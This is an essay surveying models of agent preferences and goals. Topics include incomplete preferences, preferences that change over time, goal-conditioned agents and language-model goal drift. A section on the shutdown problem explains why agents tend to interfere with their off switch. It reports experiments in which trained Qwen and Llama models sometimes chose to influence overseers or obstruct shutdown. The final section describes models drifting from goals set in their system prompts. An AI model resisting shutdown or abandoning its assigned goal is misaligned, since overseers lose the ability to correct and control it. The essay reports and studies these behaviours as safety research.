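Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. The subagents think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The value of a topping may also change with new information. For example, a mushroom pizza is useful if vegetarians are offering sausage for it. If David and John expect different offers, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. Contracts can also take a lot of effort to make, and people who keep their preferences private sometimes fail to agree on trades that would benefit everyone.

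More importantly, the argument compares the contract only with a rule of vetoing each bad step. Suppose the friends have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen's does, will accept both swaps without a contract, because the plan ends in something better than mushroom. It can also adopt a randomised plan like the third agreement and leave its preferences incomplete for choices outside the plan. The argument is therefore a good objection to the veto rule, but it doesn't establish that every capable agent will end up with complete preferences. It is strongest for a market, where real people can sign contracts and a broker can charge for arranging them. The functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's representation may only describe an agent's choices, in which case they are not parties that could sign a contract. Wentworth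 and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training could complete the preferences instead, which is possible but depends on what the designer or process selects for.

### Coalitions and unity of purpose

Merging subagents into one utility function requires knowing what each of them wants. If the friends added their utilities, they would choose pepperoni, with a total of 5 against 4 for anchovy and 3 for mushroom. But David could get his favourite, anchovy, by saying that it was worth 6 to him, which would raise its total to 7. The 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* raises this problem for weighted sums and proposes to model agents as coalitions whose members keep their own goals and decide by procedures that give them no reason to misrepresent those goals. The proposal is more a sketch of a research programme than a finished model, but it explains why an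 agent might keep its objectives separate even when a weighted sum would be more efficient.

Calling a coalition one agent still needs justification. Okasha argues that biologists can treat an organism as a single agent with a goal only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work towards the same overall end, such as survival and reproduction. A mouse's hunger and thirst meet this condition because both help to keep the mouse alive, even though they compete to control each lick. Some of the mouse's genes may not meet it. Male house mice that carry one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype can pass it to more than 90 per cent of their offspring instead of half, although males that inherit two copies are sterile.

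Incomplete preferences are compatible with unity of purpose. The two pizza lovers disagree about toppings, but neither uses any resources to thwart the other, and each accepts every change that is better for both. If they hid each other's ingredients, it would be more natural to count them as two agents. The multi-utility representation doesn't capture this difference, because the same set of utility functions could describe one undecided person or two deadlocked rivals.

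### Gaps and shutdown

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to make AI agents that don't resist being shut down. He proved in 2024 that agents with complete preferences tend to have a reason to interfere with their own off switch. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 4. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the button, the agent expects 8.2. If it can reduce that chance to 10 per cent, it expects 9.4, so it does. If the values were reversed, it would try to get the button pressed. Only an agent that values the two outcomes exactly equally will leave the button alone, and any small change in either outcome upsets the balance. (Some proposals maintain the balance by continually compensating the agent for shutdown.)

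*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the theorem's other assumptions. One is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would prefer to eat something disgusting he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop.

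A gap between two options is more robust than exact indifference, because it survives small improvements to either option. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. Such an agent prefers good work to bad work over the same period, but has a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires incomplete preferences. In its model, a robot serves a human whose preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about everything else the robot does.

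In the real world, an agent rarely chooses how long it will run. It can only change the odds. Suppose it is writing a speech and faces this choice, which comes from one of the later experiments:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Interfere with shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

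An agent that maximises its expected score will interfere. Thornley proved that an agent that satisfies POST and certain other conditions won't, because interfering lowers its score by 1 no matter when the shutdown comes. POST alone doesn't guarantee this. If U contains some functions that add a large bonus for a late shutdown and others that subtract a large penalty, interfering scores higher on the first kind and lower on the second, so the agent has a gap between interfering and not interfering and could do either. It needs a further reason to refuse, such as a principle against giving up score to shift probability between outcomes it doesn't rank.

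Thornley also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utility for each possible trajectory length and ignores how likely each length is. Here that gives 4 + 9 = 13 for doing nothing and 3 + 8 = 11 for interfering. The agent behaves roughly like someone who is certain she can't affect her chances of dying at any given moment. This partly answers Wentworth's worry about an agent that commits to a plan and defends it, because an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ won't make sacrifices to protect a long trajectory, even after it has started on one.

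### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, so the agent could choose a short or a long run. It played the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs, and received this reward for a coin of value c:

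λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the run, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at the start. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a perfect first run earns 1. A perfect second run earns 0.95 if it has the same length and 1.05 if it has the other. Alternating would therefore earn more, but the agent can't remember what it did last time. Thornley and colleagues proved that its optimal policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it can. The agents learned to approximate this policy.

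An agent that chooses at random between long and short runs is counted as lacking a preference, although random choice alone would also fit indifference. But the agents kept choosing at random when the long run offered more valuable coins, so they pass the small-improvement test if the runs are compared by coins. If the runs are compared by reward, they are equally good by design. The training therefore uses a complete ranking of rewards to produce behaviour that looks like incomplete preferences over coins.

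In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability.

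| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids and worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the other agents from memorising the training grids.

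They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, then let it choose whether to influence a human overseer to get a longer run. It did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model with ordinary training. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that had learned to pick at random between two options would do so about half the time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long one. After training, both models chose the long run about half the time and almost never chose a worse result. The researchers then gave them 500 prompts with uncertain outcomes, which the training prompts had not included. As in the prompt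 about the speech, interfering with shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every run length.

| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after training | 0.23 | 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, since both models ended well below 0.5. But a neutral agent should never interfere when doing so lowers its scores, and Qwen gave that option a probability of 0.30. Llama became reluctant to interfere even when doing so would have improved its score for every length, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. Qwen did better on this control, favouring interference that improved its scores and staying close to indifferent when interference left them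 unchanged. Both models were answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown, and the researchers have yet to test agents that could actually prevent it.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent give up a lot of value. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 1,001 in a long run. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral one chooses each half the time and averages 501. Both have perfect usefulness scores, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

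Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect neutral agents outside the training grids to work much like agents that can't affect when they are shut down, and such agents can still do most jobs well. But some jobs require an agent to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't go out of its way to recharge, even when it still has many parcels to deliver.

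## Objectives that change over time

Changing objectives differ from incomplete preferences, which can stay the same throughout an agent's life. It is not always obvious whether an agent's objectives have changed. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. A single fixed function can explain many of these cases.

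### What counts as a change of goal

A mouse that turns from food to water need not have changed its goal if its hunger and thirst are part of the state. Similarly, new information can change what someone prefers without changing her goal. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will want the left one after hearing that it has won, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. The state can also include the date. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of a man who looks forward to champagne on his birthday. He can value it more on that day than on others without changing his mind.

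Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines that he enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to bring him one of them on Friday. He should ask for the chocolate, because he wants a pleasant taste all week and only the flavour that provides it changes.

This case suggests testing whether what the agent would choose now for a later time matches what it chooses when that time comes, assuming it learns nothing new in between. If the choices match, it is harmless to describe the agent with one fixed function over richer states. The mouse that seeks cheese only on even days passes this test if, on an even day, it would already choose to have no cheese the next day.

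The philosopher Derek Parfit described a Russian nobleman who fails the test. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit land in several years and wants to give it to the peasants, but he expects that by then he will have lost his ideals and will want to keep it. His younger and older selves can disagree about what should happen to the land even if they agree on every fact about it.

A function that includes the nobleman's age could fit both choices, much as Shah's recipe fits any behaviour, but it would hide that he acts against his later self. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he asks. An agent with fixed preferences over outcomes would normally have no reason to bind itself in this way, because it would expect to choose later what it wants now. It might still do so to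 guard against mistakes or to gain an advantage in bargaining. If an agent binds itself without such reasons, that is good evidence of a real change of goal.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, model changes in which different properties of the options come to matter. They call the set of properties that currently matter to the agent its motivational state, M. A weighing relation, ≥, ranks combinations of properties. The agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when

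{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

M can change while the weighing relation stays the same. In their example, an agent chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Its weighing relation ranks the combination of both properties first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither.

| What matters to the agent | Its ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
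| Sweetness and health | Both, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes, then the other two |
| Health | The two healthy cakes, then the other two |
| Nothing | All four equally good |

If health stops mattering to this agent, it switches from the cake that is only healthy to the one that is only sweet.

Dietrich and List proved that two conditions guarantee such a weighing relation. First, the agent must be indifferent between options with the same relevant properties. Second, when new properties start to matter, its preference between two options that have none of them must stay the same. The result also requires that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing only the properties they share is possible too.

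The model can be wrong about an agent because it restricts the preferences an agent can have. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, the agent can sort its options into no more than 2³ = 8 ranks. The model also can't explain an agent that cares about both sweetness and health throughout but starts to put sweetness first, because that would require the weighing relation to change.

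Dietrich and List argue that not all such changes are responses to information. In their example, a man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. If his preferences changed only when he learned something, he would have no reason to avoid the bar. They add that learning rules out possibilities for good, so it can't easily explain preferences that switch back and forth. This second argument is weaker, since information about a changing world can reverse a preference repeatedly, as weather forecasts do.

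They are more sympathetic to treating the weighing relation as a fixed preference over options as the agent perceives them. On this view, the man's preferences stay the same, but he perceives the wine differently inside the bar. That may describe his psychology well, but a fixed preference of this kind doesn't remove the conflict between what he wants now and what he will choose later, so he still has a reason to stay outside.

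### Plans that the agent will not keep

Strotz showed that an agent's later choices can conflict with its earlier plans merely because time has passed. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after, and it halves the value of any reward that comes later than the current day. Today, the 10 is worth 5 and the 6 is worth 3, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. Tomorrow, the 6 will be worth its full 6 and the 10 still only 5, so the agent will take the 6. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

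Discounting at a constant rate avoids the problem. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the 10 beats the 6 by 8.1 to 5.4 today and by 9 to 6 tomorrow. Strotz proved that only constant-rate discounting guarantees that an agent will keep to its plans. To see why, let λ(t) be the weight on a reward t days away, with λ(0) = 1. Seen from today, the day after tomorrow counts λ(2)/λ(1) times as much as tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the ratio will be λ(1)/λ(0). If the agent is never to change its mind, the two ratios must be equal, and the same must hold for every later pair of days. Each day of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor k, so

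λ(t) = kᵗ

In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 today and 0.5/1 = 0.5 tomorrow. Adding up objectives with different constant rates also breaks the rule, as with the person who kept putting off work. The man with the birthday champagne doesn't have this problem if the extra weight depends on the date itself rather than on how far away the date is.

Inconsistent discounting doesn't always affect behaviour. If the later reward were 14, the agent would prefer it on both days, by 7 to 3 and then by 7 to 6. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* uses the term "effectively consistent" for plans that an agent has no reason to revise even though its tastes change.

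Now return to the rewards of 6 and 10, and add the option of taking 4 today. The agent's choice depends on how it deals with its later self:

- A naive agent assumes that it will keep to its plan. It turns down the 4 because the 10 is worth 5, and then takes the 6 tomorrow. By today's standards, it gets only 3.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own choices. It knows that waiting will lead to the 6, so it compares 4 with 3 and takes the 4. Strotz called this consistent planning.
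- A self-binding agent makes the 6 unavailable, for example by locking it away. It would pay up to 1 today for the lock, because the 10 is worth 5 and its best alternative is the 4.
- A resolute agent decides to wait for the 10 and then does so, without a lock. It gets the full 5.

Strotz thought that people often bind themselves, for instance by joining savings plans with poor returns. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. He suggested that people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. If there were a 25 per cent chance that the 10 would never arrive, for example, locking away the 6 would leave the agent with an expected value of 3.75, so it should take the 4.

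The agent's preference may have shifted to the 6 because that reward became more attractive when it was close, or because the agent was hungry that day. Krügel and Uhl (2023) point out that these two kinds of explanation are very hard to distinguish empirically but have very different implications for which preferences we should consider rational.

### The potential addict

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond described a person who can abstain from a drug, try it and stop, or become addicted. At first, he most wants to try it and stop, and least wants to become addicted. Once he has tried it, he will prefer addiction to stopping. If he is naive, he tries the drug and becomes addicted, but if he is sophisticated, he abstains.

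No single ranking of the three outcomes explains the sophisticated person's choices. When all three are possible, he abstains. If addiction becomes impossible, he tries the drug and stops. Removing one outcome reverses his choice between the other two, which can't happen if he always picks the available outcome with the highest utility. To explain his behaviour, an observer has to model both his present preferences and those he expects to have later.

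Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a milder case with the same structure. At 1 p.m., he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He would rather not log on than stay for thirty. A sophisticated person therefore stays offline, and one who binds himself installs an app that logs him out after five minutes.

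The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which in this case means logging on and then logging off after five minutes as planned. Pettigrew's example provides a good argument for it, because he prefers five minutes to none both before and after logging on. Resolute choice therefore gives him a better result than sophisticated choice by both sets of preferences. But it is hard to explain why he would log off after five minutes, because by then he could stay on for thirty, which he prefers.

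Pettigrew objects that resolute choice seems to rule out ever acting on new preferences. Once a resolute person can choose a plan for their whole life, they must choose the one that looks best at the time and follow it from then on. This objection is strong against resoluteness as a general rule, but weaker against sticking to a plan for five minutes, because temptation is usually short and the person disapproves of giving in both before and afterwards. The nobleman's younger self lacks similar support because his ideals may never come back.

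### Whose preferences should count

Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", so choosing for one's later selves raises the same problems as comparing the interests of different people. He would have let people bind themselves as long as the arrangement started a couple of years later, because he trusted them to divide their money fairly between two distant years but not between today and the future. The delay is sensible when the problem is impatience, but it doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because he takes sides between his future selves however far away they are.

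The simplest rule is to follow one's preferences at the time of choice. Under this rule, the young nobleman signs the document, and his older self tries to revoke it. If his wife agrees to revoke it, he will still have the land, as he would have without signing, but he will have paid a lawyer twice.

Acting only on present preferences can also lead people to reject choices that would change their values. Pettigrew considers whether to adopt a child. He now prefers to have plenty of time for his friends and voluntary work, but he expects that as a parent he would prefer to spend that time with his child. If only his present preferences count, he should not adopt, however much he would come to value being a parent.

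Another rule is to judge each moment by the preferences the agent has at that moment. This correctly selects the chocolate for Friday. It also gives a plausible answer for Erik, one of Pettigrew's characters, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at 90 if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the rides today but probably won't enjoy them at 90, so he should decline. The rule also supports letting the nobleman keep his land, since he will want to keep it by the time he inherits it.

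One of Pettigrew's two objections to this rule concerns Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that she will stop caring about it once it is finished. She will never have written the novel while still wanting to have written it, so the rule assigns no value to writing it. Yet it seems reasonable to work towards something one values.

The other objection is that the rule makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer, and she expects police work to make her value conformity more. Suppose the conservation job would leave her values unchanged and scores 7 by them. Police work scores 2 by her present values but 8 by the ones she would acquire. Under the rule she should join the police, and even the smallest gain would be enough, no matter how much her values would change.

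If a choice itself makes someone glad of it afterwards, that gladness is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around the age of 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love the child and not wish that she had had a different one, but that is hardly a reason to conceive now.

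The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences one would prefer to have. This question helps someone who takes everything seriously but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. It doesn't help the nobleman if he approves of his ideals while he has them and is equally content after he loses them.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew prefers to treat a person's successive selves as members of a group and to choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities, much like Harsanyi's weighted sum. The average for each option includes the selves that would exist if the person chose it. Suppose Aneri considers only her present self, with weight 1 − w, and one future self, with weight w. Joining the police has utility 2 for her present self and 8 for her future self, so its average is 2(1 − w) + 8w = 2 + 6w. The conservation job has utility 7 for both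 selves, so its average is 7. She should join the police only if w is more than 5/6.

Suppose the nobleman's younger self values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his older self values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. If he weights the two selves equally, giving the land away averages 5 and keeping it averages 4, so he favors giving it away at both ages.

The agreement can disappear if he favours whichever self is deciding. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post on the same proposal, suggests that a person might be permitted to give his present values a bit more weight. If the present self's weight is always 0.6, the young man favours giving the land away by 6 to 3.2, and the old man favours keeping it by 4.8 to 4, so he pays the lawyer twice, as before.

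Pettigrew replies to this kind of objection that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. That is reasonable if a person's selves at different times really are like different people, since two people who disagree can also waste money undoing each other's work. But it means that averaging doesn't guarantee that the person will stick to their plan.

A more basic objection is that the result depends on the units of each self's utilities, as it did for Harsanyi's weights. With equal weights, doubling all of the older man's utilities makes keeping the land better by 8 to 5. Pettigrew considers several ways to set a scale, one of which assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. If giving the land away and keeping it are the only outcomes, they then tie, however much more one of the nobleman's selves cares than the other.

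A more promising method measures the strength of each self's preference against something the selves value equally. Suppose a day of toothache is as bad at 60 as at 25. If the young man would endure ten days of it to give the land away, and the old man would endure eight to keep it, the two figures are comparable. This works only if the change in his ideals has not affected his attitude to toothache, which is plausible but hard to check.

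It is also unclear how much weight past selves deserve. The blog post suggests that a person may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. By this argument, the older nobleman owes his younger self little, because he inherited the land. The young nobleman in Parfit's example takes a more extreme view of his future self. He regards his ideals as essential to him and tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses them. If his older self therefore gets no weight, the average reduces to his present preferences. Averaging makes these disagreements precise, but they are now mostly about how to set the weights.

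### Transformative experiences

The nobleman at least knows what his older self will want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that both change a person's core preferences and teach her something she could not have learned without them. Paul's main example is having a first child. Paul argues that a person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and that statistics about other parents are too coarse to tell her. If so, she can't supply the future utilities that the average requires.

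Pettigrew argues that someone deciding whether to become a parent can treat her future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will value being a parent at 9 and a 30 per cent chance that she will value it at 2, which gives an expected value of 6.9. Suppose also that she values parenthood at 3 now, and would value life without children at 6 both now and later. If her future self's utilities have weight w and her current utilities have weight 1 − w, becoming a parent is worth 3(1 − w) + 6.9w = 3 + 3.9w. This is more than the value of life without children when w is above about 0.77.

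Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic because it relies on data about other people instead of on imagining one's own future. But a patient who consults survival rates before an operation can still make the decision her own, and it is not obvious why evidence about her future values should be different. Imagination may not be a better guide. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary events as for transformative ones. This counts against treating transformative choices as a special case, though it is also a reason for caution about figures such as 9 and 2.

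Paul proposes asking whether one wants to discover what the new life and the new preferences will be like. This avoids having to predict them, but the wish to discover them is itself a present preference. A curious person therefore has a reason to become a parent, while the young nobleman has no reason to find out what it is like to be a contented landowner.

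## Agents that can be given a new goal

Many machines need to change goals when asked. A cleaning robot, for example, may be asked to clean the kitchen today and the bathroom tomorrow. Models of such agents therefore treat the goal as an input.

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal, along with everything that has happened so far, and gives an action:

π(history, goal) = action

With the goal held fixed, this is an ordinary policy. The program that computes √2 fits the definition if the 2 counts as an input, that is, if the program is retargetable. One could also describe the robot as having a single permanent goal, to follow its current instruction, in which case the instruction should be one of MEG's target variables. In both descriptions, the goal comes from outside, and the model leaves out any influence the robot might have over which goal it receives.

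### Goals as conditions on histories

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A basic goal specifies a set of states and actions, and when the agent must reach that set: "now", "next" or "eventually". Basic goals can be combined into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order. The number of basic goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. Sequences can be combined into a disjunction, which the agent satisfies by completing any one of them.

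One of their examples is a robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger:

⟨kitchen, living room, charger⟩ or ⟨living room, kitchen, charger⟩

Each item here means "eventually", and the depth is 3.

The robot is at its charger both before it starts and after it finishes, so the goal can't be defined as a set of locations. Whether the robot has succeeded depends on its whole history. Its best move also depends on its history. In a hallway between the two rooms, it should turn left or right depending on which room it has already cleaned.

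As with the courier, adding memory to the state turns the goal back into a target. Two yes-or-no entries are enough for two rooms, and ten rooms need ten entries, or 1,024 combinations. But the memory needed depends on the goal, and those entries couldn't record the count needed for "clean the kitchen three times". No fixed, finite memory is enough for an agent that must accept goals of any depth, so Richens and colleagues let the policy depend on the entire history.

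Markov rewards couldn't express the task of pressing red in one room and blue in the other, but this language can, because the task is a choice between two sequences. Like a target set, though, the language has only two ranks, so it can't express the goal of the driver who always prefers to go faster.

### What competence at many goals requires

Suppose a robot can satisfy a goal by repairing a machine, which works 60 per cent of the time, or by fetching an engineer, which works 80 per cent of the time, but it has power for only one attempt. If it chooses the repair, its chance of success is 0.6/0.8 = 75 per cent of the best possible chance, so its failure rate, δ, is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

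Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n. From such an agent's policy alone, an observer can work out the probability p that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

These probabilities make up a world model in their sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that others also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. If p is 0.7, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 reveals p to within 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail at most of what it tries, reveals p about as precisely if n is 1,001.

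The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Say that pressing "forward" in the hallway takes a robot to the kitchen with probability 0.7. The observer sets a goal that the robot can satisfy in two ways. It can turn left at the start, then try "forward" from the hallway ten times and reach the kitchen at most k times. Or it can turn right at the start, make the same ten tries, and reach the kitchen more than k times. The robot can't affect how the tries come out, so an optimal robot's first turn shows which result is more likely:

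| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The switch at k = 7 means that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more tries would narrow the range. A robot with δ = 0.2 has to make the same turns, because turning right at k = 7 would give it only 62 per cent of the best chance. A robot with δ = 0.4 could turn right at k = 7, so the observer might see the switch at k = 8 instead.

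Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had to infer both the goal and the planner. Here the observer assigns the goal and assumes that the agent is competent, instead of relying on a theory of how it plans. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions and a route from every state to every other. It assumes that the agent sees the true state, doesn't randomize its actions and has unlimited time.

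A single simple goal would reveal much less. If the robot only ever has to reach its charger eventually, moving at random succeeds with probability 1 in such an environment, so its policy need not contain any information about the floor. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must reach on the next step without having learned any of the probabilities. It has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know whether that action works 90 per cent of the time or 20. The probabilities matter when the agent has to compare long courses of action.

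Having one goal therefore differs from being able to take on many. But the theorem's premise comes close to stating its conclusion, because an agent that chooses well between bets on "at most seven out of ten" and "more than seven out of ten" must already have a good idea of the probability. The theorem's significance depends largely on whether agents that are skilled at ordinary tasks are also skilled at such bets. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues gave agents increasing amounts of training and recovered a model of the environment from each. The models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the method can work with agents that are not competent at every goal, at least in a small environment.

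The model may also omit rare events. If p is 0.001, the theorem allows an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 an error of 0.005, which is five times p. The theorem establishes only that the policy contains the information, and the agent might not use it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent that sometimes acts at random still reveals the probabilities if δ is below ½. At ½, it could toss a coin before each first turn and meet the standard without knowing anything. Cifuentes also found simpler bets for agents that don't randomise. If p = 0.7, an optimal robot prefers to bet on three successes in a row (0.34) rather than one failure (0.30), but it prefers one failure to four successes in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place p between 0.68 and 0.72.

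The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and with unlimited time a robot that wanders at random will complete the ten tries as well as any other robot. It only has to know which bet to take, and it may win without ever finding out that it has won. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal while knowing nothing about that world. A penalty for slowness might also undo the result.

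### Agents that choose their next goal

An underwater vehicle may be out of contact with its operators for weeks, so it can't always wait for someone to supply a goal. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes agents that select goals for themselves. Formally, a function β(s, g) = g′ takes the present state and goal and returns the next goal, which may be the same one. A simple version has four steps:

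1. The agent compares what its plan predicted with what its sensors report, and looks for a discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a goal that responds to the explanation.
4. It adds this goal to the ones it already has and chooses which to pursue.

Aha's group gave a small underwater vehicle three goals: reach a starting point, survey an area and return. During the mission, the researchers simulated another vessel nearby. The vehicle detected engine noise as a discrepancy, but attributed it to a passing vessel and formed no new goal. When it detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile and searching for it, so it retreated to a safe point. It resumed the survey once the pings stopped. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay.

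Hand-written rules each attached a priority number to the goal they produced, and the vehicle planned for the goal with the highest number. This is a form of lexical priority, since no amount of unfinished surveying could outweigh a retreat. Aha's program for simulated air combat is closer to a weighted sum. It describes a goal as preferred levels of several desires, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy, and weights each desire by how critical it is. But rules still determine when the program should change its goal.

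*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a volume of workshop papers, includes a survey of other methods. One simulated rover forms a goal to recharge whenever its battery falls below 50 per cent. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft takes its goals from recordings of expert players. Another program learns which goals to select through reinforcement learning, but people designed its reward for that game.

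These agents all change their goals according to rules, drives or a reward that they don't change in the same way, so a fixed objective over richer states could again describe each of them. Aha similarly accepts that an agent with a complete list of which goal to pursue in every situation would only have to look up its goal. Goal reasoning is more useful when nobody can write that list in advance.

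A simulated car in the same volume shows why it can help to suspend a goal. When the car skids on ice during a turn, its ordinary steering detects that it is off course and turns the wheel further, and the car crashes into a building. An improved version detects that its actions no longer have their expected effects. It puts safety ahead of the route, steers in the direction of the skid and brakes. It misses the turn, stops beyond the ice and then plans a new route to the same destination.

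### Keeping an assigned goal under pressure

A language model usually receives its goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the rest of a conversation. Later text may favour a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by making four models the portfolio manager of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt gave the model one of two goals, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the model could buy and sell stocks. The fast-growing companies were all polluters, so the model couldn't serve both goals. It also received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to adopt it.

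Their score for drift through action compares the share of its available money that the model puts into the right stocks with and without this pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Over 30 quarters, with 20 runs per setting, a plain prompt led to scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of it, since a manager told to maximise profit might still give some weight to complaints about pollution.

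Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored each quarter separately:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

With 70 per cent in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones, the drift is 0.3. This score can return to 0 if the model corrects itself, unlike the earlier score, which adds up all purchases so far.

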